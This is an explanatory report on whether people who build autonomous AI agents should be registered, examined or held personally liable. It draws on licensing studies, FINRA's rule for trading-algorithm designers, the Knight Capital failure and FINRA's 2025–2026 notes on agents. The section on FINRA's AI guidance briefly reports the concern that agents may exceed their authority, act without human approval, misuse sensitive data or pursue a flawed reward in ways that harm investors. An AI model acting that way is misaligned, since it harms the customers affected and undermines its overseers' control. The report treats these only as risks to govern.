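# Registration and personal accountability for people who build autonomous AI agents

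## What registration, examinations and personal liability are meant to do

Occupational regulation determines who may do a job and who is accountable when it goes wrong. The rules for doctors, lawyers, engineers, teachers and stockbrokers differ considerably, but they all assume that a person does the work. Someone who trades securities for customers at an American brokerage firm must first register and pass an examination. Someone who writes software that pays invoices, answers customers or deletes files without human approval may not have to do either. Since 2017, however, people who design trading algorithms at those brokerage firms have also had to register.

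An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. Its builder is anyone who designs, trains, assembles or substantially changes it, and its deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to work and sets its task. Whether builders should register, sit examinations or answer personally for their agents depends on how such requirements have affected conduct in occupations that already have them.

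People often use "licence" to mean any of several different arrangements. Registration is the entry of a named person on an official list, with or without a test of competence. Lobbyists in Washington, for example, appear on a public register without taking an examination. Licensure is a legal ban on doing certain work without official permission, which the authority can withdraw. In American states that license hairdressers, cutting hair for money without a licence is illegal. Certification is a statement by a professional body or an employer that a person is competent. An uncertified car mechanic may lawfully do the same repairs as a certified one. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes the same distinction between certifications, which come from non-governmental bodies, and licences, which come from a government agency and give legal authority to work. In *Certification and licensing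 status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, the bureau reports that 21.6% of employed Americans held a licence and another 2.5% had only a certification.

A qualification examination is a test that a person must pass before registration or licensure. Passing it does not by itself give permission to practise, just as a learner driver who has passed the theory test still may not drive alone. Some licences do not require an examination. Wisconsin, for example, admits graduates of its own law schools to legal practice without a bar examination. Personal accountability means that a named individual, and not only the employer, can face discipline, damages, fines or prosecution. It does not depend on a licence. A bicycle courier who knocks down a pedestrian may have to pay damages, even though riding a bicycle requires no licence.

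### The people behind an agent

It is less clear who is responsible for an agent's actions than for a haircut, because several people supply the agent's parts. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists these parts in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026): a model that interprets requests and makes plans; instructions in ordinary language that set the agent's role and limits; memory; tools that let it change files, move money or call on other agents; and controls and logs that restrict and record its actions.

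Three companies share the work of building an agent with HubSpot Breeze, a product for making business agents. OpenAI trains the model, and HubSpot, a business software company, supplies the templates and the software around the model. An employee of a third company then fills in a template and chooses the event that triggers the agent, which can run in the background with no human approving its actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents of this type as a joint product of the platform and the business user, neither of whom can fully see or control what the other contributed. This arrangement is common among the 30 widely used agents the index documents. Nearly all of them rely on one of three model families (GPT, Claude or Gemini), and most of the companies selling them did not train the model themselves.

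*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is divided along this chain. The developer of the model knows its limitations and typical failures but not what people will use it for. The firms that adapt the model to a purpose are often smaller and less technically able, yet they shape it for the setting where harm occurs. The user understands that setting best but may know nothing of the failures found earlier in the chain. The recipient, at the end of the chain, had no part in any of it. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so no contributor created them alone.

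European law distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular environment. Other risks, such as the reproduction of sensitive training data, are easier to deal with in the model than in every product that uses it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that under the EU's AI Act, a deployer who substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose legally becomes a provider. An office manager who rewrites an agent's instructions and gives it access to the payments system may have become a provider without noticing.

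Regulators normally hold people responsible for what they know about and control. Reed and colleagues argue that autonomy weakens both knowledge and control, because the user sets the goal but the agent picks the means. They would keep the firm using the agent primarily responsible and add duties for others according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. This principle is sensible, but it would be hard to use it to decide which individuals belong on a register.

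### Five ways a regime could improve conduct

The simplest aim of such a regime is to keep unsuitable people out. If it works, places that tighten their entry requirements should see fewer of the worst entrants than places that don't. *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* reports something close to this for American secondary school teachers between 1991 and 2007. Stricter rules, especially those requiring academic coursework, raised the bottom of the quality distribution without significantly lowering the top. "Quality" here means the selectivity of the college a teacher attended, which does not directly measure their teaching. Joshua Angrist and Jonathan Guryan, whose work Gorman (2003) summarised in *Teacher Certification Raises Salaries but not Quality*, used a similar measure, the average admission test score at the teacher's college, and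 found no observable effect from compulsory teacher tests. Both results can be true, since improving the bottom of a distribution may not change its average much.

Preparing for an examination might also teach people rules they would otherwise break out of ignorance. If so, the same people should make fewer mistakes after studying than before, mainly in the subjects on the syllabus. An example from teacher training is discouraging. From 2014 a growing number of American states adopted the edTPA, a semester-long assessment in which trainee teachers submit lesson plans, classroom videos and reports. Bobby Chung and Jian Zou, in a research brief for the Cato Institute, compared states before and after adoption and found no evidence that pupils' test scores improved. New teachers who had completed the assessment felt less prepared, perhaps because the paperwork took time away from practice.

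Sanctions work differently, by deterring people who are already practising. An individual who could lose a licence, and with it a livelihood, has more to fear than a firm that can treat a fine as a cost of business. If deterrence works, the same practitioners should behave better after punishment becomes more likely or more severe. Deterrence cannot prevent a harm that nobody could foresee, and Reed and colleagues cite the view that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is transparent. Sanctions could still discourage builders from knowingly skipping a test or switching off a log.

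Nobody can punish a responsible person without first finding them. Agents are easy to create and they cross from one organisation to another, so an injured party may not even know which company to complain to. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese identity system intended to solve this problem. A person proves their identity once, then links each agent by registering the agent's cryptographic key and accepting a digital credential; sub-agents that use the parent's tool server inherit the link. The design also takes account of operators' interest in not revealing their identity to every platform they deal with. If traceability helps, investigators should identify a responsible individual more often and sooner, and people with bad records should find it harder to get work. However, the Chinese system links an agent to its operator, who may not have helped build it.

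The remaining mechanism is meant to help employees who want to behave well resist managers who want to release a product quickly. "I could lose my licence" is a stronger reply than "I don't like this", especially if any replacement would have to say the same. Certification gives much less protection, since the employer can lawfully give the job to someone without a certificate. Good evidence that licensing has this effect would be documented refusals that led employers to delay or change a product, with more of them among licensed staff than among unlicensed staff in similar jobs. Such evidence is scarce because refusals that work quietly leave no record.

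### Why the evidence is hard to read

The largest potential source of error is the selection effect, a difference in conduct that arises because different people pass or enter, not because the regime changed how anyone behaves. Suppose 1,000 people apply to join an occupation. Of these, 900 are careful, and 1% of them will commit misconduct during their careers. The other 100 are careless, and 20% of them will. An examination that teaches nobody anything passes 800 of the careful applicants and 50 of the careless ones.

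| | Careful | Careless | Total | Expected offenders | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 800 | 50 | 850 | 18 | 2.1% |
| Fail | 100 | 50 | 150 | 11 | 7.3% |
| All applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% |

People who pass the examination offend less than a third as often as people who fail (2.1% against 7.3%), but requiring it reduces misconduct by much less than two thirds. Without the requirement, the misconduct rate would be 2.9%. Permanently excluding everyone who failed would lower it to 2.1%, a fall of about a quarter, but would also turn away 150 people, 139 of whom would never have done anything wrong. If everyone who failed instead retook the examination and passed, the requirement would not reduce misconduct, yet a researcher who compared first-time passers with repeaters would still find the same difference between them.

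Research on lawyers runs into this difficulty. In *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, Anderson and Muller (2019) collected the public records of 240,707 Californian lawyers and modelled discipline against examination scores. They estimate that over a 35-year career about 3.8% of lawyers who passed at the first attempt are disciplined, against more than 12% of those who needed several attempts. A lawyer who only just reached the pass mark has an estimated 8.8% chance of discipline, compared with 19% for one who scored 110 points lower on the 2,000-point scale. Anderson and Muller do not claim that this relationship is causal. They had no individual scores and inferred them from the law school each lawyer attended, so they cannot separate the effect of a low score from other effects of attending a particular school, including the kind of practice its graduates enter.

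Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, studied what happens when a state starts to require the exam. During the 1980s four states abolished the "diploma privilege", which Wisconsin still has, and began to examine all law graduates. Lawyers licensed with and without the exam received public sanctions at similar rates for the first ten years of their careers. Small differences emerged after that, and larger but still modest ones after two decades, so any protection the exam gave took at least a decade to show up in sanction rates.

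A study from AccessLex, an American legal education nonprofit, compared pass marks in up to 48 jurisdictions with disciplinary figures for 2013 to 2018 and found no relationship. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* reports that Wisconsin lawyers admitted on the basis of their diplomas face public discipline at the same rate as those admitted by other routes. Neither finding is conclusive, because states differ in how actively they discipline lawyers, and people who study law in Wisconsin and stay there may differ from those who arrive from elsewhere. Rozema's design is better because the rule changed while much else stayed the same.

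Judging a licensing rule too early can also mislead. *Teacher Licensure Tests* (2020) found that Massachusetts teachers with higher scores on the state's licensing tests later earned better performance ratings and added more to their pupils' results. When the state waived those tests in the pandemic, emergency-licensed teachers did about as well as their colleagues in the first year, but later entrants were less effective in mathematics and science (Schwartz, 2025, *What Happened When States Dropped Teacher Licensing Requirements?*). A plausible explanation is that a new rule first affects people who had already chosen the occupation, and only later those whom it attracts or puts off. A one-year trial of a register for agent builders could look harmless, or useless, for the same reason.

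Discipline figures count only the misconduct that a regulator detects and chooses to act on. In Anderson and Muller's data, 97.3% of lawyers have no public record of discipline, and almost none acquire one in their first ten years. Muller later wrote on his blog, Excess of Democracy, that the California bar had closed 87 complaints against one lawyer over 20 years and recommended disbarment only after a conviction for money laundering. He called the public record the "tip of the iceberg" and said fuller records might make the link between scores and discipline stronger or weaker. Unrecorded misconduct can also make a successful regime look like a failure, because making people easier to trace will probably raise the number of recorded offences at first, even if the true number is falling.

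### The cost of restricting entry

Economists have long been suspicious of licensing because any requirement that takes time or money discourages some people from entering a profession. Those already in it can then charge more, which gives them good reason to want the requirement. Angrist and Guryan found that compulsory tests raised teachers' pay by 3 to 5%. They also explained that a test can lower quality because capable people with other well-paid options may take those instead. Software developers seem to fit that description. Chung and Zou estimate that the edTPA cut the number of new teaching graduates by 9 to 11%, mostly at less selective universities and those with many minority students. Removing a requirement does not automatically bring people back, however. The research Schwartz describes found no definitive evidence that the pandemic waivers increased the supply of teachers,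 although it could rule out only large effects.

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) is the fullest attempt to add up the gains and losses from licensing. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing makes workers better and customers willing to pay more, but that this greater willingness to pay offsets only 80% of the rise in prices, and higher wages cover only 60% of the cost of the training the law requires. They also estimate that employment falls and that the net loss is 12% of occupational surplus, the total benefit that workers and customers get from the occupation, with workers bearing 70% of that loss.

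This is strong evidence against licensing the occupations it covers, those that only some states license. The Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* explains that it reveals little about doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses, or about cashiers and waiters, whom no state licenses. A comparable estimate for agent builders would need some states to license them and others not to.

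## The American rule that registers designers of trading algorithms

The nearest equivalent to a register of agent builders is in the American securities industry. According to National Law Review's *NASD Rule 1032(f)*, the people chiefly responsible for a brokerage firm's trading algorithms have had to pass the same examination as human traders since 30 January 2017. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, proposed the requirement in March 2015. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA, approved it on 7 April 2016. The rule applies only to "associated persons", FINRA's term for people who work for a member brokerage firm or are under its control.

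### What FINRA wanted to fix

Before the change, an employee who traded shares for a firm away from an exchange had to register, but a programmer whose software placed the same orders might not have to. FINRA first proposed the change in *Regulatory Notice 15-06* (2015), arguing that algorithms do the work of traders, so their designers should know what traders know. It worried that some designers knew too little about securities rules and that others thought they didn't need to know them.

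FINRA had found inadequate risk controls, and had seen algorithms send orders without checking their accuracy and flood markets with messages. Some algorithms had made wash sales, trades in which the same party is in effect both buyer and seller, which make a share look more actively traded than it is. Others had mishandled short sales, in which someone sells shares they do not own, expecting to buy them back later. American rules require a firm to mark such orders as short and to locate shares it can borrow before it sells.

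FINRA believed that better education could have prevented some of these violations. That is more plausible for some than for others. A developer who has never heard of short-sale marking will not program it, but a firm with no limit on its total exposure may understand the danger and have put off the work. FINRA did not publish a count of the violations or estimate how many came from ignorance.

Better technical safeguards would not be enough, because an algorithm can run exactly as its programmer intended and still break the law if nobody told the programmer what the law required. For example, two of a firm's algorithms might trade with each other all day without malfunctioning.

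Besides educating employees of electronic trading firms, FINRA wanted to hold them accountable for their part in algorithmic trading. According to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule Amendment Requiring Registration of Associated Persons*, the rule lets FINRA discipline registered people who create or modify an algorithm that breaks the rules. Because the rule combines a qualification exam with a form of personal accountability, it is harder to tell which of the two is responsible for any improvement.

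### Which systems count

The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2016) sets out FINRA's final definition of an algorithmic trading strategy, which is an automated system that generates or routes orders or related messages, such as cancellations. A system that only passes on whole orders to a market is excluded. The definition covers a program that buys a fund and sells the shares the fund holds whenever their prices diverge, and one that breaks a large order into small pieces to avoid moving the price.

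The rule does not cover a router that sends a customer's order for 1,000 shares to an exchange in one piece, but it would cover the same router if it split the order into ten orders of 100. IEX, a trading venue, asked FINRA about a router that splits orders this way, and FINRA confirmed that the rule covers it.

Systems that only give advice are exempt. The rule does not cover the designers of an automated investment service that builds customer portfolios, provided the service cannot send orders itself or through a linked router. Bad advice can still lose a customer money, but FINRA said it wanted to begin with systems that could cause illegal market activity without material human intervention.

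FIA PTG (2015), an association of more than 20 firms that trade their own capital, wanted a wider definition. It argued that partly automated systems often carry the same risks as fully automated ones. For example, software that marks short sales for a human trader can mark them wrongly. FINRA declined to extend the rule to partial automation in general and said it would reconsider once it had some experience. The narrower definition is a weakness if the rule is meant to ensure that programmers know the law, because a programmer's ignorance does not depend on whether a trader clicks a button afterwards.

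### Who has to register

People must register if they are "primarily responsible" for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, or if they supervise or direct that work day to day. Designing means deciding what the strategy should do, and developing means turning it into working code.

FINRA illustrated this with the example of a head trader who decides what strategy the firm needs and explains it to a lead developer, who supervises the programmers writing the code. The head trader must register as the person responsible for the design, if other trading duties have not already required it. The lead developer must register too. The junior programmers do not have to, because they carry out someone else's instructions. The chief technology officer to whom the lead developer reports does not have to register either, unless that officer is involved in the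 daily work. If one employee devises the strategy, writes the code and maintains it, only that employee has to register.

FINRA exempted junior programmers partly to avoid registering whole technology departments. It wanted each firm to have at least one responsible person who understood both the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the product would comply with the law. It expected that person's knowledge to influence everyone working under them. This may well happen in a team of four, but in a large team a junior programmer can make dozens of small decisions that the lead developer never sees.

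Even the firm can find it difficult to decide who is primarily responsible. FIA PTG explained that a trading system usually contains many algorithms, which separately process market data, manage orders, control risk and value assets. Engineers, analysts, traders and operational staff may each look after a part. The association wanted firms to decide for themselves whom to register, and FINRA largely agreed. But FINRA refused to exempt whole job categories, such as infrastructure developers, because registration depends on what a person does to the algorithm. If a strategy comes from a committee that includes salespeople and research analysts, its members do not all have to register as long as the firm designates a suitably registered person as primarily responsible for what the strategy must do.

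A "significant modification" is generally any change to the code that affects the logic and functioning of the strategy. Replacing the strategy's benchmark index would normally count, but switching to a different market data supplier normally would not. FINRA still advised firms to track, test and approve smaller changes, since an unregistered person may make them.

The rule treats algorithms from outside suppliers differently according to how much the brokerage firm contributes:

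| Arrangement | Who must register |
|---|---|
| The firm buys a finished algorithm and had no part in making it | Nobody as designer or developer, but whoever monitors its performance must hold a registration |
| An outside company builds an algorithm to the firm's order | The employee who directs the outside company |
| The firm later changes the logic of an algorithm it bought | The employee primarily responsible for the change |

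The supplier's designers do not have to register in any of these cases, because they are not associated persons of the brokerage firm. The firm remains responsible for what the algorithm does, but the people who know most about its design may never have studied the rules. A similar exemption for AI agents would leave out even more of the people who help build them, since most companies that sell agents did not train the underlying model.

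Each registered developer also needs a registered supervisor. Many developers report to technology managers who have never traded, so FINRA lets a firm assign them a supervisor on the trading side for this purpose. A developer may then answer to one person for deadlines and another for compliance. This could give the developer someone else to raise concerns with, although the trading supervisor may want the algorithm released just as quickly.

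### What the examination tests

The examination is the Series 57, which FINRA designed for entry-level securities traders. According to FINRA's *Series 57*, it has 50 scored questions, 41 on trading activities and nine on records, trade reporting, clearance and settlement. Candidates have 1 hour and 45 minutes and need 70% to pass. The training company Knopman Marks recommends 40 to 50 hours of study on its course page, *Series 57 Exam Prep*. A member firm of FINRA or of a similar body must sponsor the candidate.

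Candidates must also pass a general test of the securities business. FINRA's *Securities Industry Essentials® (SIE®) Exam* describes a multiple-choice test of 75 questions that also lasts an hour and 45 minutes, costs $100 and is open to any adult. Together, the two tests take about as long as the single exam that preceded them, which had 125 questions and lasted three hours and 45 minutes, according to Knopman Marks' *The Series 57* (2015).

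Registered developers must also take the same continuing education as traders, which in 2015 was required every three years. FINRA considered a separate examination for algorithm designers but decided that the traders' examination, the Series 57, was the best fit. This follows from its view that the problem was ignorance of securities law. The Series 57 covers two job functions, neither of which is software testing, and a developer could pass it without knowing how to release new code safely.

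A week or so of study is a small burden compared with a law degree or a medical residency. It probably keeps few careless people out of the occupation, so any benefit would have to come mainly from what candidates learn or from the threat of discipline.

### The evidence behind the rule

FINRA adopted the rule without knowing how many people it would affect or what it would cost. It had asked firms to estimate the number of new registrants, the number of firms affected and the cost of monitoring compliance, but received no figures. It said it could not make an accurate estimate itself because firms organise the work so differently. It had heard only anecdotally that some firms employed significant numbers of people in these roles.

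FINRA received six comment letters and counted three as generally supporting its goal. Susquehanna International Group, a trading firm, objected most directly. It argued that registration would discourage well-qualified developers from working for FINRA's members, so less qualified people would build the algorithms and markets might become less stable. Angrist and Guryan raised the same worry about teacher tests. FINRA acknowledged the risk and replied that it had kept the rule narrow, but neither side offered data.

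Susquehanna thought robust controls on trading systems would do more good than registration. It also suggested training technology staff without registering them, and having registered colleagues chaperone them. FINRA replied that in-house training was important but not a suitable substitute, and gave no evidence for this. Registration differs from in-house training in at least one way, because a regulator can look up and discipline a registered person but learns very little from an employer's training certificate.

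FIA PTG proposed an even simpler alternative, clarifying that staff who were already registered had to check whether automated software complied with the rules. This would have left traders responsible for judging code they might not be able to read, whereas FINRA's rule at least requires someone on the technical side to know the law.

Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, suggested running such rules as pilots or giving them an expiry date. FINRA refused, saying that regular reviews of examination content and continuing education would keep the requirements up to date. A well-designed pilot might have shown whether registration reduces violations, which those reviews cannot do.

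When the SEC asked for comments of its own, it received one letter, from the Association of Registration Management, which supported the proposal. In its *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2016), the SEC accepted that better education "may reduce" the misconduct FINRA had described, but it cited no study of whether examinations had reduced such misconduct among human traders.

There appears to be no published evaluation of the rule since then, or any published case in which FINRA disciplined a firm for leaving an algorithm designer unregistered. The lack of cases may mean that firms comply, or that breaches are hard to detect because each firm decides who is primarily responsible for an algorithm.

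Researchers could still evaluate the rule because, as the National Law Review noted, it did not initially cover proprietary trading firms outside FINRA's membership. With access to order records, they could compare how often members and non-members mismarked short sales before and after January 2017. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups do different kinds of business and the SEC was already proposing to bring many of the non-members into FINRA. Researchers could also compare member firms whose lead developers had to register for the first time with those whose lead developers had already registered.

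FINRA can take action over faulty algorithms without using the registration rule. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Mismanaging Order Algorithms* describes a firm that sent 635 orders to the market at prices far from the best then available. FINRA censured the firm and fined it $100,000 for failures of risk control and supervision. Glen Barrentine, commenting on the case, thought the firm could probably have avoided it by testing the effect of a technology change.

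### Would an examination have saved Knight Capital?

The best-documented failure of a trading algorithm happened on 1 August 2012, three years before FINRA's proposal. Knight Capital, a brokerage firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million through an error that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the error in enough detail to show where a registered, examined developer might have made a difference.

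Knight's router received customers' orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the markets until it had filled each original order. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once an order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. If someone activated the function after that, it would keep sending child orders even after the original order was filled.

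In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the software setting that had formerly switched on Power Peg. A technician copying the new code missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight did not require a second technician to do so.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders after it had filled the customers' orders. While processing 212 of those customer orders, the router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Trying to fix the problem while trading continued, its staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

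FINRA's rule would have covered the router, which divided orders into smaller ones. The new code probably counted as a significant modification, so whoever led its development would have had to register. The technician who made the immediate mistake, missing the eighth server, probably would not have had to register or take an examination. FINRA generally excludes staff who integrate an algorithm into a firm's systems and test the connections, because they do not design or develop it.

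The SEC identified three procedures that could have prevented the loss or exposed the fault in advance. A second person could have checked the deployment. Knight could have tested Power Peg again after moving the counter in 2005. It could have monitored the 97 automated e-mails that went to staff before the market opened, which mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These are ordinary precautions in software engineering and operations, and passing an examination in securities trading would not have taught anybody to take them.

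An examination might have helped with the safeguards missing later in the process, because a developer who had studied the SEC's market access rule might have asked about them. The rule requires brokerage firms to have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed a preset capital limit. Knight's router had no check that compared the orders leaving it with the orders that had entered it. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop trading.

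However, Knight's compliance department had already considered that question in 2011, when it reviewed the firm's controls against the market access rule with help from business and technology staff and found them satisfactory. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A developer who had once answered questions about the rule might have missed the problem too, since a review devoted to the rule missed it.

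Knight also broke the short-sale rules, as some of the algorithms on FINRA's list had done. It marked short sales as ordinary ones and did not locate shares to borrow. The malfunction caused these breaches, since nobody at Knight had intended the sales, and teaching the developers about short-sale marking would not have stopped Power Peg.

The effect of personal accountability is harder to judge. The order names only the firm, which paid a $12 million penalty, under 3% of what the error had already cost it. Knight had a strong financial reason to avoid such errors, and it had received a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It repaired that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders. A lead developer whose own registration was at risk might have insisted on a wider review or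 a second check of the servers. The order does not show whether anyone at Knight wanted such precautions and was overruled, the situation in which a personal duty would help most.

For failures like Knight's, Susquehanna's argument for better controls on the systems themselves looks stronger than FINRA's case for registering designers. FINRA could fairly reply that it designed its rule mainly for algorithms that break the law while working as intended, but it also hoped to reduce other faults, including inadequate risk controls.

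### The futures regulator's abandoned proposal

At about the same time, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, proposed a more ambitious rule called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have registered certain trading firms, even if they held no customers' money, but it did not focus on individual designers. The firms would have had to give the CFTC their source code without a subpoena. The rule would also have specified the risk controls that the firms, their brokers and the exchanges had to use.

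The CFTC published the proposal in December 2015 and received 54 comment letters, then 19 more after a public meeting and 27 on a revised version. The total was 100, compared with seven for FINRA's rule. Commenters objected to registration, the technical requirements and the loss of control over source code. In June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the proposal. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) also rules out pursuing proposals to register additional classes of market participants.

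Heath Tarbert, the CFTC's chairman, criticised the assumption that automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading. He also thought a list of controls written in 2015 would have gone out of date, because technology and markets had changed a great deal in five years. He preferred to give exchanges general duties to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions, to apply risk controls to all electronic orders and to report significant incidents. He thought the exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator did. Brian Quintenz, another commissioner who supported the change, believed all the exchanges already had such controls, which suggests the new duties would have required little of them.

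The failure of Regulation AT is weak evidence against registering designers. Tarbert called the source-code provision the most problematic part, and FINRA's rule had no equivalent. FINRA was also registering more people at firms that were already its members, whereas the CFTC would have brought in firms that had never registered. Tarbert's objection to fixed technical requirements also applies less to an examination, because FINRA can change the questions without rewriting the rule. The episode does suggest that a modest registration rule is much easier to pass than one that gives officials access to the product. But a regulator that can see only a developer's name and examination result will learn little about whether the software is safe.

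### What FINRA has said about AI agents

FINRA has taken a different approach to AI agents, describing their risks in *GenAI*, a chapter of the annual oversight report it published in December 2025. According to the chapter, agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or misuse sensitive data, and a long chain of reasoning may make their decisions difficult to trace. A badly designed reward function, the measure of success used to train or guide an agent, could lead it to make decisions that harm investors. General-purpose agents may also lack the specialist knowledge that a task requires, a concern similar to FINRA's in 2015 that developers of trading algorithms did not know the industry's rules.

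FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where a human should oversee it, how to track its actions and how to restrict what it can do. It says that its existing rules still apply, including the duty to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. It does not propose an examination or a register for the people who build agents.

In January 2026 FINRA published *Types of AI Agents*, a short paper on the agents its members were beginning to explore. It describes six kinds, including agents that write and test software, watch for market manipulation or execute trades. FINRA states in a disclaimer that the paper creates no new requirements and does not reinterpret existing ones. Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, wrote in an accompanying post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, that firms' usual methods of supervision may not be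 enough. Agents lack the unwritten know-how that people pick up at work, he wrote, and may be harder to understand and predict than those methods allow for.

FINRA did not explain how its registration rule would apply to the six types. An agent that analyses the market and sends its own orders seems to fit the 2016 definition of an algorithmic trading strategy, so the employee primarily responsible for designing it should already have to register. An agent that answers customers' questions or looks for fraud does not fit the definition if it cannot generate or route orders, so an employee can build it without passing the Series 57.

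## What securities examinations and registers did to misconduct

FINRA extended its qualification exam to algorithm designers without evidence that the exam had improved the conduct of human traders. Researchers have since found some evidence from elsewhere in the securities industry. American stockbrokers and investment advisers have taken exams for decades, and public registers list each person's complaints, dismissals and penalties, so economists can follow the careers of more than a million people and see who got into trouble.

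### An examination with fewer questions on ethics

The best evidence that an examination can change conduct comes from the Series 66. People take it to qualify as investment advisers, on average after five years in the industry. The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state regulators, designs the examination and FINRA administers it, according to MIT Sloan. One part covers rules and ethics, including record-keeping, permitted forms of pay and the fiduciary duty to put a client's interests before one's own. The other part is technical. NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) lists topics such as the debt-to-equity ratio and the internal rate of return.

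On 1 January 2010, NASAA cut the share of questions about rules and ethics from 80% to 50%, in response to calls for more technical training. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter used this change in *Can ethics be taught?* (2020) to test whether an examination's content affects what people do after passing it. They had records of nearly 1.2 million representatives and advisers who worked at American brokerage firms between 2007 and 2017.

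They compared advisers who worked for the same employer, in the same place and in the same year, but had passed different versions of the examination. For example, they would compare two colleagues at a firm's Denver office in 2014, one who had qualified in 2009 and one in 2010. Otherwise they might have measured differences between firms, which are large. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) found that more than one adviser in seven had a misconduct record at some firms, but only about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

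Advisers who had passed the older version of the exam, which had more questions on rules and ethics, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct in any given year after passing (Sutherland, 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*).

A difference of a fourth is large in proportion but small in number of cases, because few advisers have new misconduct recorded against them in any one year. *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) puts the yearly rate at 0.44%, or 44 in 10,000, for a broad group of brokers and advisers. If people who passed the newer Series 66 had the same rate, the rate for those who passed the older one would be 33 in 10,000, which is 11 fewer cases a year per 10,000 advisers. A firm with 100 such advisers would have about one case fewer every nine years.

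The real difference may be larger. The 0.44% figure covers only people who were still registered with a financial regulator in 2022, and misconduct makes people more likely to leave. Egan and colleagues report rates of about 1% a year across American counties between 2009 and 2013. At that rate, the difference would be about 25 fewer cases per 10,000 advisers.

### Why the older version might have worked

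Advisers who passed the newer version of the examination had studied fewer rules, but ignorance of the rules cannot be the whole explanation for why they committed more misconduct. Kowaleski and colleagues looked separately at theft, fraud and deceit, which people know to be wrong without studying for an examination, and found that these advisers committed more of those offences too. *Can ethics be taught*, a summary from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, gives the number of such incidents as 18,754.

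Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that the examination affected what advisers thought was acceptable. Sutherland calls this "priming", by which he means that early exposure to the material prepares people to behave well later. He also suggested in MIT Sloan's announcement that ethics training makes people value their reputation more and feel worse about misconduct.

A selection effect is also possible, and the result for theft does not rule it out, because a less honest group of recruits after 2009 would also steal more. Kowaleski and colleagues allowed for differences in experience and argue that selection into the qualification does not fully explain their findings.

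The pass mark rose to 75% on the same day as the exam's content changed, and the Hedge Fund Law Blog expected pass rates to plummet. The higher pass mark should have kept out more weak candidates. If advisers are like the Californian lawyers whom Anderson and Muller studied, weak candidates get into more trouble, so the advisers who qualified later should have behaved better. They behaved worse, so if anything the higher pass mark probably hid part of the effect of the content change.

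The date is harder to separate from the content, because everyone who qualified before 2010 took the older version and everyone who qualified later took the newer one. On the same day, the legal and regulatory questions in a related examination for advisers, the Series 65, fell only from 45 to 40 out of 130, according to RIA Compliance Consultants' *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations* (2010). If misconduct rose just as much among people who passed the Series 65 after the change, the period would be a better explanation than the syllabus.

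The older version had its greatest effect on the least experienced advisers. It had little or no effect on those who had already committed misconduct as sales representatives or had spent several years in the industry. Walsh reports in an MIT Sloan article, *Can ethics be taught?*, which shares the study's title, that the older version often had no effect at firms where misconduct was common.

The examination seems to have worked best on newcomers with clean records at respectable firms, who were probably the least likely people in the industry to commit misconduct. A new register of agent builders would begin mostly with people who already have jobs and habits, so an examination might do little in its first few years even if it eventually worked.

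Ethics training also seems to have affected which firms people were willing to work for. After news broke in 2016 that Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts, its advisers who had passed the older version of the exam were the most likely to leave. Across the industry, when more of these advisers left a firm, a scandal there was more likely the following year. Walsh reports that they were 6.5% more likely to leave firms that were about to have a major scandal.

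That is some evidence that preparing for an examination can make employees more likely to resist bad employers, although leaving is not the same as refusing to take part in misconduct. Someone who resigns quietly may protect nobody, and the firm loses a person who might have objected. The increase in departures is also hard to detect. About 19% of advisers without recent misconduct change or lose their jobs each year, according to Egan and colleagues. If the 6.5% is a proportional increase on a similar rate, it amounts to about one extra departure per 100 advisers. A regulator with records from many firms might notice that, but a customer or a single manager would not.

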